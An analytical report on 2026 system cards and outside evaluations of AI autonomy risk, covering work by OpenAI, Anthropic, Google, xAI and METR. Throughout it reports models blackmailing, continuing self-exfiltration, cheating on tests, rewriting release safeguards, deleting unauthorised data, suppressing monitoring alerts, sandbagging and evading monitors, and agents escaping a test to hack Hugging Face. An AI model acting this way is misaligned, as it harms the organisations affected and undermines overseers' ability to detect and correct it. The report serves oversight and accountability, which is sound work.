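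Anthropic varied the set-up in a later study. Willison, a programmer who blogs about AI, describes two further scenarios, in which researchers tested whether models would leak company information or kill an executive. In some blackmail experiments, the researchers gave the model an explicit goal, such as serving American interests. Variations like this help show whether the behaviour comes from the threat of replacement, the assigned goal or the wording of the prompt, which a single scenario can't do.

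In a result more relevant to self-copying, the card reports that when Anthropic told Opus 4 it had already escaped from the company's servers, the model generally carried on establishing itself outside without questioning whether it should. It started an escape itself only in a few extreme cases, such as when it found evidence that its developers were about to retrain it for a Russian mercenary group. Anthropic gave no rate for either behaviour. Late in training, it had noticed that its usual methods barely discouraged the model from continuing an escape, and it acknowledged that this behaviour was still largely present in the released model. To prevent a real escape, Anthropic relied on its security and on the model's reluctance to start one.

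### Google's tests of stealth and situational awareness

Google's *Gemini 2.5* report lists its stealth and awareness tests under "Deceptive Alignment", although they measure what the model can do rather than how it tends to behave. In a stealth challenge, testers give the model a devious goal and see whether it can achieve it without raising suspicion. In one of the awareness challenges, the model has to notice that its settings limit the length of its answers, then change those settings to finish a longer task. Google reasons that a model needs basic situational awareness and the stealth of a top human expert before it could do severe harm by sabotaging code, research or decisions, so its intentions matter much less if it lacks these abilities.

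Gemini 3 Pro solved 3 of 11 awareness challenges and 1 of 4 stealth challenges, compared with 2 of 11 and 2 of 5 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Google refers to five stealth challenges in one part of the Gemini 3 Pro report and four in another, so the two stealth scores may not cover the same tests. On one stealth challenge, Gemini 3 Pro did much worse than the older models. Refusals, poor elicitation or sandbagging could cause such a drop. Google checked for sandbagging and found none, but it doesn't explain the drop in the main text. It also doesn't say there how many of the model's 50 attempts had to succeed for a challenge to count as solved.

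Google ran these tests on an earlier version of Gemini 3 Pro and expected the final version to perform similarly. The evidence about what the model tends to do came from unnamed outside testers, who found "a substantial propensity for strategic deception in certain limited circumstances". Google thought severe harm very unlikely because the model was not good enough at stealth. This is reasonable for a model that solves one stealth challenge in four, but the public did not learn what the circumstances were or how often the deception happened.

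Google published even less about Gemini 3.1 Pro. In *Gemini 3.1 Pro Aces Benchmarks, I Suppose*, Zvi complained that Google reported gains in this area and impressive results without giving details, and that it then said the model was too inconsistent to reach the level of concern.

### xAI and the MASK test

MASK first uses a neutral question to find out what the model believes, then puts it in a situation where lying would be convenient. A false statement counts as a lie only if it contradicts the stated belief, so the test can distinguish dishonesty from ignorance.

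Under xAI's limit of 50 per cent, a model can lie in nearly half of such situations and still pass. Grok 4's rate of 43 per cent was close enough to the limit that the number of test questions matters. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error would be about 3 percentage points. With 100, it would be about 10, so the true rate could be above the limit.

Honesty matters for autonomy because people supervise an agent partly through its own reports of what it has done. But MASK tests a model's statements in short exchanges, and xAI reported no test in which Grok 4 worked on a long task that it could have sabotaged. MASK also wouldn't have detected Grok 4's tendency to look up Elon Musk's opinions before giving its own, because this didn't involve lying.

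### OpenAI's replays of real work

OpenAI comes closest to measuring how models behave in everyday use. It takes records of real tasks that its employees gave to Codex, its coding agent, and has a new model redo the final turn of each conversation while another AI model simulates the tools. A monitoring model grades any misconduct from 0 to 4, largely by reading the new model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before acting. Level 3 means conduct that a reasonable user wouldn't expect and would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking or disabling a monitoring system. Level 4 means conduct that is part of a broader misaligned plan.

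In July, GPT-5.6 Sol took level 3 actions more often than GPT-5.5 in these replays, according to OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). In a case from internal use, an employee authorised the model to delete three virtual machines. It couldn't find them, so it picked three others without asking and ran a destructive clean-up that may have lost unsaved work. OpenAI described the absolute rates as low but showed them only in a chart. It also found an increase of similar size when it monitored its staff's use of the model, which is good evidence that the replays reflect how the model behaves in practice.

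OpenAI gave the counts for Astra. In replays of 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged Astra 34 times (0.063 per cent) and Sol 73 times (0.135 per cent) at level 3 or above, and it gave neither model a level 4. Chance is unlikely to explain the whole gap. If the flags are independent, the figures are consistent with a true reduction of about 30 to 69 per cent. The monitor also flagged Astra less often for minor misconduct, in 13.6 per cent of tasks compared with 19.5 per cent for Sol, but flagged it more often for searching for passwords and other credentials.

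In one of Astra's level 3 cases, a safeguard allowed staff to release software only from the main version of the code. The user wanted to release an emergency change from an unreviewed version, and Astra rewrote the safeguard to permit it.

OpenAI did not include GPT-5.5 in this comparison. Sol had behaved worse than GPT-5.5, so halving Sol's rate might make Astra better than both models or only return it to GPT-5.5's level. Readers can't combine the two cards to find out, because OpenAI had expanded its list of misconduct categories from 6 to 11. At 100,000 tasks a day, even a rate of 0.063 per cent would still mean 63 serious actions a day. OpenAI warns that results from its own staff's tasks do not directly measure safety in public use.

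The Astra card also has results from staged tests, most of which show large improvements:

| Staged test | What counts as a failure | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very hard hacking exercises | Attacking an easier target outside the exercise | 55.4% | 0% |
| Blocked command | Retrying or getting around the block | 5% | 0% |
| Warnings and access errors | Looking for another way past the barrier | 64% | 19% |
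| Office tasks, no confirmation rules | Unauthorised payments, leaks or other harm | 18.8% | 3.4% |
| Office tasks, with confirmation rules | The same | 8.0% | 3.0% |

The first three rows show results at the models' highest reasoning effort. The Next Web (2026) reports that when OpenAI launched Astra, it put Sol's rate of exceeding its authorised scope at 48 per cent. That figure probably comes from the hacking test at a different setting, which shows how much a behavioural score can depend on the setting.

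OpenAI's text doesn't give the number of runs in the hacking test, but there must have been at least about 75, because Astra solved the exercises legitimately 1.3 per cent of the time. Seeing no attacks in 75 runs would still be consistent with a true attack rate of up to 4 per cent. OpenAI warns that the test covers only two planted targets and doesn't show that Astra would respect every boundary. The same card supports this warning by reporting that the UK's AI Security Institute saw Astra attack forbidden targets in the institute's own simulation.

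### When a model recognises a test

A test that finds no misbehaviour is less reassuring if the model recognised that it was being tested, which is called evaluation awareness. It is usually measured by having another AI model search the chain of thought for remarks about being tested. OpenAI found such remarks in 9.6 per cent of Astra's replayed tasks and 2.8 per cent of Sol's, compared with 0.76 per cent of the original conversations, which came from several models.

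Anthropic's and Google's models, like OpenAI's, have shown signs of recognizing tests. Claude Opus 4 sometimes noted in its reasoning that it was probably undergoing safety testing, and the Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #66* mentions that Anthropic saw a tendency towards evaluation awareness in Claude Opus 4.5. Google found "a number of more subtle examples" in which Gemini 3 Pro indicated that it knew its surroundings were artificial, but did not say in the main text how often this happened.

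A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose that a model always behaves well when it recognises a test:

rate when unaware = observed rate / (1 − share of runs in which the model is aware)

If Astra was aware in 9.6 per cent of the replays, its rate of severe actions when unaware would be 11 per cent higher than the observed rate. It would be double the observed rate if Astra was aware in half of the replays, and 100 times as high if it was aware in 99 per cent. An observed rate of zero can't be corrected this way, because dividing zero by any other number still gives zero.

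A model may recognise a test without writing that down, so the amount of awareness it expresses is not the main concern. Transformer, a newsletter about AI, points out that Astra writes out less of its reasoning than earlier models, so its true rate of awareness may be higher than the measured one. OpenAI repeated its comparison without the tasks in which either model mentioned a test, and Astra still had 57 per cent fewer severe flags than Sol. That check is useful, but it can't exclude tasks in which a model recognised the test and didn't mention it.

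For the replays, OpenAI prefers to measure how realistic they are. It shows a judge, GPT-5.6 Sol, a real transcript and a replayed one and asks which is real. Sol chose Astra's replay 42.6 per cent of the time, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. This suggests that the replays are fairly convincing to Sol, but Astra is a stronger model and might notice clues that Sol misses.

OpenAI also measures a wider category, "metagaming", which covers any reasoning about how someone will grade, reward or monitor the model. A narrower measure, "oversight gaming", covers cases where the model appears to act on that reasoning in a way that undermines the test. The narrower measure is closer to what readers need to know, because a model can notice a test without changing its behaviour. But OpenAI acknowledges that reading a model's reasoning can't establish what caused its actions. Six days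 after publishing the Astra card, OpenAI revised this section, explained that it had renamed the narrower measure since the previous card, and removed a comparison chart that it thought was confusing.

Awareness of being tested can also make a model look worse than it is. A model that treats its environment as a toy one may be careless because nothing real appears to be at stake. This may have happened in the blackmail scenario, where the incriminating emails were so conveniently placed that the model could have treated the scenario as a story.

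### Redwood's objection and the developers' answer

Redwood Research, a nonprofit that works on keeping AI systems safe even if they turn out to be hostile, has a more basic objection to alignment assessments, the parts of system cards that report on behaviour. Ryan Greenblatt and Buck Shlegeris explain it in a 2024 essay, *The case for ensuring that powerful AIs are controlled*. A model secretly working against its developers would have strong reason to behave well during tests, so good behaviour does little to distinguish a trustworthy model from a capable, deceptive one. A card that presents falling rates of misconduct as evidence of safety therefore makes the assessment look more reliable than it is.

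Redwood's alternative is to assume the model might be hostile and test whether the safeguards would stop it. Testers make the model try its hardest to cause harm and see whether the monitoring catches it. The test doesn't depend on the model having good intentions, although the model could still deliberately try less hard than it can.

In OpenAI's tests of this kind, when testers told Astra to, it could deliberately underperform without the monitors noticing, and it could sometimes get sabotage past them. Its chain of thought was also less likely than Sol's to contain incriminating information. The monitor used in the replays relies on the chain of thought, so it may have missed a larger share of Astra's severe actions than of Sol's. If it caught 80 per cent of Sol's but only 37 per cent of Astra's, the two models would have taken severe actions equally often. I don't think a gap that large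 is likely for conduct such as deleting data, which OpenAI found a monitor can usually detect from the actions alone. It is more plausible for subtle sabotage of research, where a deliberate error can look like an honest mistake.

The developers still have a serious case for using these assessments. Anthropic argued that if Opus 4 had been hiding its misconduct, some of the attempts would have been clumsy enough to notice. Across dozens of variations and dozens of hours of human review, Anthropic saw only blatant misconduct. When testers asked the model to do something harmful secretly, it consistently gave itself away. Together, these findings are fairly persuasive for Opus 4, but much less so for a model like Astra, which can sometimes avoid detection.

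OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) describes alignment as the "primary lever" for preventing misconduct and monitoring as an additional layer. On that view, a developer has to measure behaviour as well as it can, because no monitor will catch everything. OpenAI built several of the staged tests after it had finished training Astra, so the model can't have learned the answers, and the results agree with those of the replays. These results are good evidence that overeagerness, the cause of most of the misconduct OpenAI describes, leads Astra to overstep its instructions less often than it does Sol, but they are weak evidence about a model that is deliberately hiding something.

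Transformer reports that Tomek Korbak, a safety researcher at OpenAI, was also "deeply worried" by the decline in how well monitors can follow a model's reasoning, and said there was currently no good substitute for such monitoring. In *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentator on the forum LessWrong called a model that misbehaves less often but hides it better "exactly the scary combination".

Google's rules now allow evidence about behaviour to decide a release. The version of its framework dated 17 April 2026 on Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety* page adds a lower threshold for stealth and situational awareness. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that this threshold is meant for harm that is significant but not severe. Under Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework*, the company may deploy a model that reaches this threshold if safeguards reduce the risk enough, or if it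 judges the model "very unlikely to possess the propensities" that would make it dangerous. In the second case, as long as the model is secure against theft, the decision could depend entirely on an alignment assessment of a model that is already good at stealth.

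## Results from outside evaluators

If Google releases a model because its staff judge it unlikely to misuse its skill at stealth, it matters whether anyone outside the company agrees, but few organisations are able to judge. METR, which has published the most about autonomy, measures the length of tasks a model can complete and reviews companies' arguments about their own risks.

The UK's AI Security Institute tests some models before release. OpenAI's system card made public the institute's finding that GPT-6 Astra attacked forbidden targets in a simulation. The institute has also estimated how much Astra can do without writing out its reasoning, which matters because monitors read that text to catch misconduct. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* cites the institute's estimate that, in mathematics, Astra can solve problems this way that take a person about 30 minutes. The article's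 own tests, on a wider range of tasks, suggest 15 to 40 minutes. The same researchers had earlier expected models to reach 30 minutes around the end of the decade.

Apollo Research, a London group, tests AI models for deception. In the Claude Opus 4 card, Anthropic disclosed that Apollo had advised against releasing an early version of the model because it schemed and deceived too often. Anthropic said it had since fixed most of the problem. Apollo's warning applied to an unreleased version, so it doesn't show how the released model behaves, but few companies have published such unfavorable findings from an outside evaluator.

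The US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, has contributed less on autonomy. In September 2025 it published a report on DeepSeek's models, which it could test without the company's help because anyone can download them. It found that agents built on these models were far more likely than agents built on American models to obey malicious instructions planted in the material they were working with. This finding concerns the risk of outsiders hijacking an agent and provides little evidence about what the agent would do unprompted.

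Some cards, including those for Google's Gemini 3 Pro, xAI's Grok 4 and Meta's Llama 4, name no outside tester of autonomy. METR partly filled this gap for Grok 4 by publishing a measurement on 20 July 2025, 11 days after the model's release and a month before the date on xAI's card.

### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR's main measurement is the time horizon, the length of task that a model completes at a given success rate. METR measures a task's length by the time a skilled person needs to complete it. A model with a two-hour horizon usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

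METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR has more than a hundred tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. It hires professionals, who average about five years' experience, to attempt most of the tasks, and takes the geometric mean of the times of those who succeed. For some tasks it has only an expert's estimate of the time. It then uses a small practice set to choose a scaffold for the model, runs the model six times on each main task, and checks the runs for cheating.

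The last step is to fit a curve that predicts success from the human time. It can be written like this:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

Here *t* is the time a person needs, *h* is the 50 per cent time horizon and *b* controls how quickly the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is 1/(1 + 1), or 50 per cent.

Suppose Heron, the invented model, solves eight of ten one-hour tasks and two of ten 16-hour tasks. The curve that fits both results has *h* = 4 hours and *b* = 1, because 1/(1 + 1/4) is 80 per cent and 1/(1 + 16/4) is 20 per cent. Heron's time horizon is therefore four hours, although it never attempted a four-hour task.

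If Heron had solved four of the long tasks instead of two, its horizon would have doubled to about 8.5 hours. But the length of task it completes 90 per cent of the time would have fallen from about 27 minutes to 17, even though it would have done no worse on any task. This happens because the curve has only two adjustable numbers, so a change at one end moves the other. METR (2026) acknowledges the problem and would prefer a more flexible curve.

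The professionals start each task without background knowledge, so METR compares them to new hires or freelancers. An employee who knows the code would often be faster. The tasks are also tidier than most jobs, with clear instructions and automatic scoring.

### From two hours to the edge of the scale

| Model | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (August 2025) | 2 h 17 min | about 1 to 4.5 h |
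| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max (November 2025) | 2 h 42 min | 75 min to 5 h 50 min |
| Claude Opus 4.6 (February 2026) | about 12 h | 5.3 to 66 h |
| Claude Mythos Preview, early version | at least 16 h | Outside the reliable range |

On METR's newer tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's horizon is between three and four times GPT-5's, before allowing for a correction that METR made to its calculations in March. The rise looks like a factor of five if GPT-5's estimate is taken from the older tasks. When METR (2026) introduced the newer, larger set in January, GPT-5's estimate rose by 55 per cent, to about three and a half hours, while Claude Opus 4.5's rose by only 11 per cent.

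The intervals also get wider. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, explains that METR, where she works, has few very long tasks and often has to guess how long they would take a person. Opus 4.6 succeeds at nearly every task in the set, so a handful of runs determine its score. METR treats any figure above 16 hours as unreliable. The result for Mythos Preview shows that the model is very good at such tasks, but it doesn't show whether its horizon is 20 hours or 200.

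In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam argues that the horizons exaggerate what AI can do in practice. He compares them with data on real work inside OpenAI and Google, and finds that models there manage much shorter tasks. OpenAI's internal horizon at an 80 per cent success rate also grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. This is a serious objection to forecasts based on the trend, but a weaker one to rule-out claims, because a test that overstates a model's ability is more likely to raise a false alarm than to miss a danger.

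METR's *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated its time horizons on 20 November. Newsroom America's *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report by MIT Technology Review, describes newer METR tests with much longer tasks and some open-ended ones. Progress on tasks that a program can score was still exponential, but when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its researchers found none of the designs useful. Anthropic's staff had complained about the same weakness in judgement, which time horizons based on automatic scoring would not reveal.

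### Three horizons for GPT-5.6 Sol

METR's attempt to measure GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 failed because the model cheated. It cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same standard scaffold. In some runs, its intermediate submissions contained hidden code that revealed the tests it would have to pass, and in another task it extracted the source code that contained the expected answer.

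METR (2026) calculated the horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure (METR's usual method) | 11.3 h | 5 to 40 h |
| Discard the run | 71 h | 13 to 11,400 h |
| Count as success | Over 270 h | Outside the reliable range |

METR warned that none of these numbers was a robust measurement. The upper limit of 11,400 hours is more than five years of full-time work.

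How METR treats cheating affects its estimate of a model's time horizon. Suppose two of Heron's four successes on the long tasks were cheats. Its horizon would be 4 hours if METR counted them as failures, about 4.7 hours if it discarded them and 8.5 hours if it counted them as successes. The spread is much larger for Sol because the cheating affected several of the few long tasks that could have determined its horizon more precisely.

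The two ways of scoring cheating also measure different things. Counting it as failure can understate a model's ability, because the model may have been able to do the task honestly. Counting it as success gives the model credit for engineering work it didn't do. But getting around a test's rules is also a skill, and it may be the more worrying one for autonomy risk.

### What the cards and the outside reports leave out

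OpenAI placed GPT-5.6 Sol below its High threshold for AI research. METR concluded only that the model could not fully automate AI research and did not reach the much higher Critical threshold. The two conclusions are compatible, but METR's doesn't confirm OpenAI's. After its own measurement failed, METR based its conclusion on the long-term trend and on benchmark scores that OpenAI had supplied.

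In its post, METR does not report how often Sol cheated or the number of runs. In the card, OpenAI shows the rate of severe misconduct only in a chart. Readers of both documents learn that Sol cheats and oversteps its instructions more than other models, but would struggle to say how much.

METR found the misconduct somewhat reassuring, because if OpenAI could catch cheating and concealment, it would probably catch worse tendencies too. METR added that it might worry more if future models misbehaved much less, because they might have learned to avoid detection. Ten weeks later, OpenAI reported that Astra took severe actions about half as often as Sol, and that some of Astra's sabotage was harder for monitors to catch. METR had already warned that an ordinary pre-release test can't determine whether a model behaves better or has learned to avoid detection, since that takes deep access to a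 company's internal systems.

METR's report on GPT-5 and OpenAI's system card each contain something the other lacks. METR's report covers AI research, self-replication and sabotage, and considers whether slightly improved versions could become dangerous. METR did not assess the model's alignment, but it used another AI to read GPT-5's reasoning. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says this helped show that the model was unlikely to be underperforming on purpose. METR did not make clear which version it had tested. When a reader pointed this out, Lucas Sato, a METR employee, agreed and said OpenAI's card was clearer that it was GPT-5 Thinking.

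Sato also listed what METR had redacted, including longer extracts from the model's reasoning and details of an "assurance checklist", a set of questions OpenAI had answered about whether the test results could be misleading. He said that none of the redactions affected the conclusions. That is reassuring about METR's honesty, but readers can't judge OpenAI's answers, which were part of the reason METR trusted its results.

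Including unreleased models can change estimates of how much Anthropic's progress has accelerated. In the card for Claude Haiku 5.5, a smaller model, Anthropic reported that its progress had accelerated by a factor of 1.7. METR's November assessment put the factor at 1.9, with an interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR explained the difference by saying its figure included new models Anthropic had not yet released. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that Anthropic had finished training three of these between July and October.

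The difference between 1.7 and 1.9 is small relative to the uncertainty, but it brings the estimate close to Anthropic's criterion of 2. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to AI and was confident that faster growth in training compute had not caused it. If that share applies to the extra 0.9, AI alone would have raised the pace to about 1.7 times its earlier level (1 + 0.8 × 0.9). That is less than a doubling, though a doubling is well within the interval. In *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, thezvi quotes Cotra's view that Anthropic appeared to have crossed its threshold already.

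METR's estimate has weaknesses of its own. The index is based on tasks that are easy to check, and the years before October 2025 may have been unusually slow. METR gave little weight to informal polls in which Anthropic's staff said the newest internal model made them about 12 times as productive.

### The Frontier Risk Report

System cards accompany releases, so they can miss a company's most capable model if it hasn't been released. To examine such models, METR ran a pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in February and March 2026. Each company gave METR access to its most capable internal models, including their unedited reasoning. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers the risk that AI agents cause harm inside the companies that build them.

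According to its *Progress Report* (2026), METR concluded that agents inside AI companies plausibly had both the ability and the motive to start a minimal "rogue deployment", a group of agents running on their own without people knowing. This was more alarming than anything in the system cards of those months. The word "minimal" matters because starting such a group is much easier than keeping it going once staff start looking for it.

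In April, OpenAI wrote that it had no evidence that GPT-5.5 could copy itself out of the company's systems. This doesn't contradict METR, because an agent that already has permission to start jobs on a company's computers could launch more copies there without stealing any files. The tests reported in the cards mostly measured whether models could do research or overcome barriers, so a model could score below the tests' thresholds and still be able to misuse the access it already had.

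### What METR gets to see, and what it may publish

| Evaluation | METR's access | Developer's control over the text |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, June 2026 | Final model, a "railfree" version and unedited reasoning | Had to approve the post |
| Claude Opus 5.5, September 2026 | Ten business days of remote access | Could edit the draft; METR approved the final text |
| Frontier Risk Report, February to March 2026 | Internal models and unedited reasoning at four companies | Approved the non-public evidence used |
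| OpenAI's monitoring, July to August 2026 | Three weeks on site, with internal code and some staff | Could redact; METR could not disclose redactions |
| Anthropic's research, August to October 2026 | 11 weeks with internal data and staff interviews | Could redact; METR could disclose redactions |

A "railfree" model is apparently one without the usual safeguards, so refusals are less likely to distort its score.

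METR had only ten business days to evaluate Opus 5.5. A full time-horizon evaluation takes at least one to two weeks, and longer if tasks break. METR instead used five tasks, including a low-budget contest to speed up the training of a small language model. METR (2026) called the evaluation preliminary and said it was not meant to verify whether the model complied with any threshold in Anthropic's policies. Anthropic's card contains the same text, so comparing it with METR's report can't reveal an omission.

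METR and Redwood Research each sent one person to OpenAI to examine its internal monitoring. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that they worked on OpenAI's devices, which could not leave the building. The evaluators gave OpenAI a 61-page report, and the public got a broad summary. They had agreed not to reveal what OpenAI removed, so readers can't tell whether the summary left out anything important.

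At Anthropic, METR saw much more, was free to disclose the heavy redactions, and published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. For the Frontier Risk Report, METR stated that it had lost nothing important to redaction beyond what it noted in the text.

### How independent is this evidence?

METR does not accept payment for this work. Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* reports that METR is funded by donations, but that AI companies give it access to their models and free use of them, which it also needs for its other research. A company that dislikes METR's conclusions could withdraw both. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) contrasts this arrangement with the strict independence required of bank examiners.

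There is little sign that this dependence has made METR timid. In May, METR (2026) wrote that Anthropic's February report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and Anthropic still gave METR deeper access that summer. METR's staff also said that OpenAI's review of the GPT-5.6 post had not led them to change its conclusions or tone.

The contracts are a bigger weakness, because OpenAI could legally have blocked any conclusion about risk that depended on its confidential information. METR pointed this out and told readers not to treat the evaluation as "robust formal oversight". A published finding is good evidence of what METR believes, but the absence of a warning is much weaker evidence, because the company decides whether METR gets access and may have a veto over what it reports.

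Evaluators can avoid those conditions by testing a public model without the company's help, as METR did with DeepSeek-V3 and R1, but they give up the chance to influence the release or study internal models. METR's coverage of public models is also patchy. Its tracker, as updated to 8 May 2026, lists Claude Opus 4.7, Grok 4.3 and GPT-5.5 as having no time horizon, and METR warns against treating the tracker as a complete record.

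In September 2026, Anthropic promised a more permanent arrangement in which outside evaluators would work inside the company, and OpenAI pledged to match it. Mother Jones reports that Anthropic is giving six METR staff "employee-like" access to its offices and researchers. The November assessment did not come from this team, and Sam McCandlish of Anthropic said that work on the assessment was separate and had begun well before the promise. The embedded team does not appear to have published any findings by the end of November.

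## Real-world behaviour that tested what the cards had said

Developers run their own agents all year, while outside evaluators usually have a few weeks with a model. In 2026 some of the developers' agents got out of test environments and into other organisations' computers. Such events can be used to check the cards without relying on another test. The check is fair only if the card described the same model in a similar setting, but often the model or the setting was different.

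The first dispute of the year was about the wording of a card, and it began before any of these break-ins came to light.

### GPT-5.3-Codex and the missing safeguards

OpenAI published the card for GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. The model was the company's first to launch with a High rating in cybersecurity. At that level, OpenAI's framework requires special safeguards against the model itself deceiving people, sabotaging safety research or hiding what it can do (Nolan, 2026, *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law*).

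Most of the safeguards in the card targeted criminals who might misuse the model. OpenAI had been monitoring its staff's use of Codex for five months, but the monitoring was asynchronous, so it examined the model's actions afterwards and couldn't stop them. OpenAI acknowledged that this would not be adequate for a formal report on safeguards for internal deployment, but it took the results as a sign that the model had little tendency to misbehave.

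In a note below this passage, OpenAI explained why it thought it was still following its framework. It wrote that the existing wording was "ambiguous" and could suggest that any internal deployment of a model rated High in cybersecurity needed those safeguards. OpenAI had meant to require them only when High cyber ability occurred "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. It promised to clarify this in a later version.

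There is some logic to this, because a model that can break into a computer but loses track of its plan after an hour is unlikely to carry out an escape that takes days. But the argument works only if OpenAI can tell whether a model has long-range autonomy, and in the same section it admitted that it lacked "robust evaluations and thresholding" for this. It relied on proxy tests, which measure something related, and named only one, the set of command-line tasks called TerminalBench. A company spokesperson told Nolan that internal experts, including OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, had confirmed the conclusion. Without a threshold, though, no test score could have shown that the model lacked long-range autonomy.

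Better evidence for OpenAI's position came from Irregular, a security company that tested a nearly final version of the model. In Irregular's *Model Evaluation*, the model completed none of the multi-stage attack scenarios. It often started well, then lost track of what it was doing between stages or failed to adapt when an early assumption proved wrong.

Other results in the card suggest greater autonomy. OpenAI itself wrote that the model's performance on simulated networks suggested "improved long-horizon autonomy". CAISI, the US government's testing centre, saw it make progress on difficult cyber tasks over tens of hours. Apollo Research gave it 0.88 out of 1 for sabotage, compared with 0.75 for GPT-5.2, and found that it outperformed human experts. However, Apollo used short tasks, instructed the model to commit sabotage, and did not test whether it could avoid detection. Overall, the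 evidence is much stronger for the claim that no long-range autonomy has been observed than for the claim that the model lacks it.

### The complaint and its outcome

The Midas Project, a watchdog group, accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, which requires large developers to follow their published frameworks. It argued that OpenAI had released the model without the required safeguards and couldn't prove that they were unnecessary, since an earlier and weaker OpenAI model was already the leading model at completing tasks autonomously. The group added that even if the rules were unclear, OpenAI should have clarified them before the release. Tyler Johnston, its founder, called the alleged violation "especially embarrassing" because the law lets companies write their own plans and requires little more than following them.

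OpenAI said it was confident that it had complied. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the advocacy group Encode, read the documents and did not find them ambiguous. Gallagher's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, which gives the Midas Project's side, reports that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz and the former OpenAI researcher Steven Adler came to the same conclusion. Gallagher also points out that no independent body exists to settle such a dispute before a model ships.

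OpenAI published its narrower reading in the card of the model that needed it, which gives outsiders the same reason for doubt as if it had chosen a threshold after seeing the results. OpenAI may have intended this reading all along, but a clarification dated before the tests would have been far more convincing.

In February, California's attorney general would neither confirm nor deny an investigation, and no official finding on the complaint is publicly known. It is therefore still unclear whether a company can rely on its own later interpretation of a framework that the law requires it to follow.

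xAI has interpreted its rules narrowly too. Gallagher reports that a week after publishing its 50 per cent limit on dishonesty, the company released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 per cent on MASK. xAI argued that the limit did not apply to a model designed for coding. That is a weak excuse, since a coding agent can do more damage by misreporting its work than a chatbot can.

Holden Karnofsky, who helped design Anthropic's original framework, has described the incentive behind such readings. He wrote that the old rules created "an enormous amount of pressure to declare our systems lack relevant capabilities", although he didn't believe the pressure had led Anthropic to make unreasonable decisions.

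### The attack on Hugging Face

In July, OpenAI was running a cybersecurity test on GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable, unreleased model. The agents escaped from the test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and data for other developers. Nolan (2026) reports in *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* that the agents were trying to get the answers to the test. METR's August investigation suggested a slightly different aim, that they were mainly trying to work out how the test was scored.

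IBTimes UK's *California sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* summarises the state's account that about 700 agents took part in the attack over roughly two and a half days. Hugging Face noticed the attack first, according to AWP's *Kalifornien verklagt OpenAI wegen Hacking-Attacken*. OpenAI's August incident report dates the attack to 11–13 July and says OpenAI discovered on 20 July that its own agents were probably responsible. The week-long gap illustrates OpenAI's February statement that its monitoring could not prevent harm.

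The unreleased model had no card. GPT-5.6 Sol's card, published the same month, and METR's June tests warned readers that Sol would break rules to finish a task, but not that hundreds of agents might do so together, for days, against a real company.

A more specific warning came only in September, in the GPT-6 Astra card. In that card's hacking exercises, Sol at its highest effort went after a target outside the exercise in more than half of runs, which is close to a small-scale version of what happened in July. If OpenAI had included that figure in Sol's own card, outsiders would have had good reason to ask how securely the company was testing the model.

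The February card also described a simulated network in which GPT-5.3-Codex set off too many alarms to finish its task until it found a way to delete the alerts. After OpenAI fixed the flaw that allowed this, the model kept trying similar methods without success. OpenAI called this "realistic but unintended tradecraft" and discussed it as evidence of skill. In October OpenAI reported that agents deployed inside the company had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). The February result was relevant to how models behave as well as to what they can do, but OpenAI had filed it under cyber capability, where a reader interested in sabotage might miss it.

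### Did the attack prove the critics right?

Johnston told Nolan that the models that attacked Hugging Face "clearly" had long-range autonomy, so OpenAI could no longer use its February argument to justify going without the safeguards. This is a strong point about the July models, but it is weak evidence about GPT-5.3-Codex, an older model that OpenAI had assessed five months earlier.

The attack raises a doubt about the criterion itself. Not For Private Gain (2026), a coalition critical of OpenAI, counts more than 17,000 actions in the attack, an average of about 24 for each of the 700 agents. A few agents may have worked for days, but it is also possible that many short efforts added up to a long campaign. If so, a test of how long one agent can work alone would understate what a group of them can do.

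Critics also questioned OpenAI's High rating for GPT-5.6. Under OpenAI's framework, a model reaches the Critical level if, without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems, or can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a well-defended target from only a general goal. OpenAI must then halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards. Calvin, Johnston and Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network all thought the attack appeared to meet the criteria for Critical.

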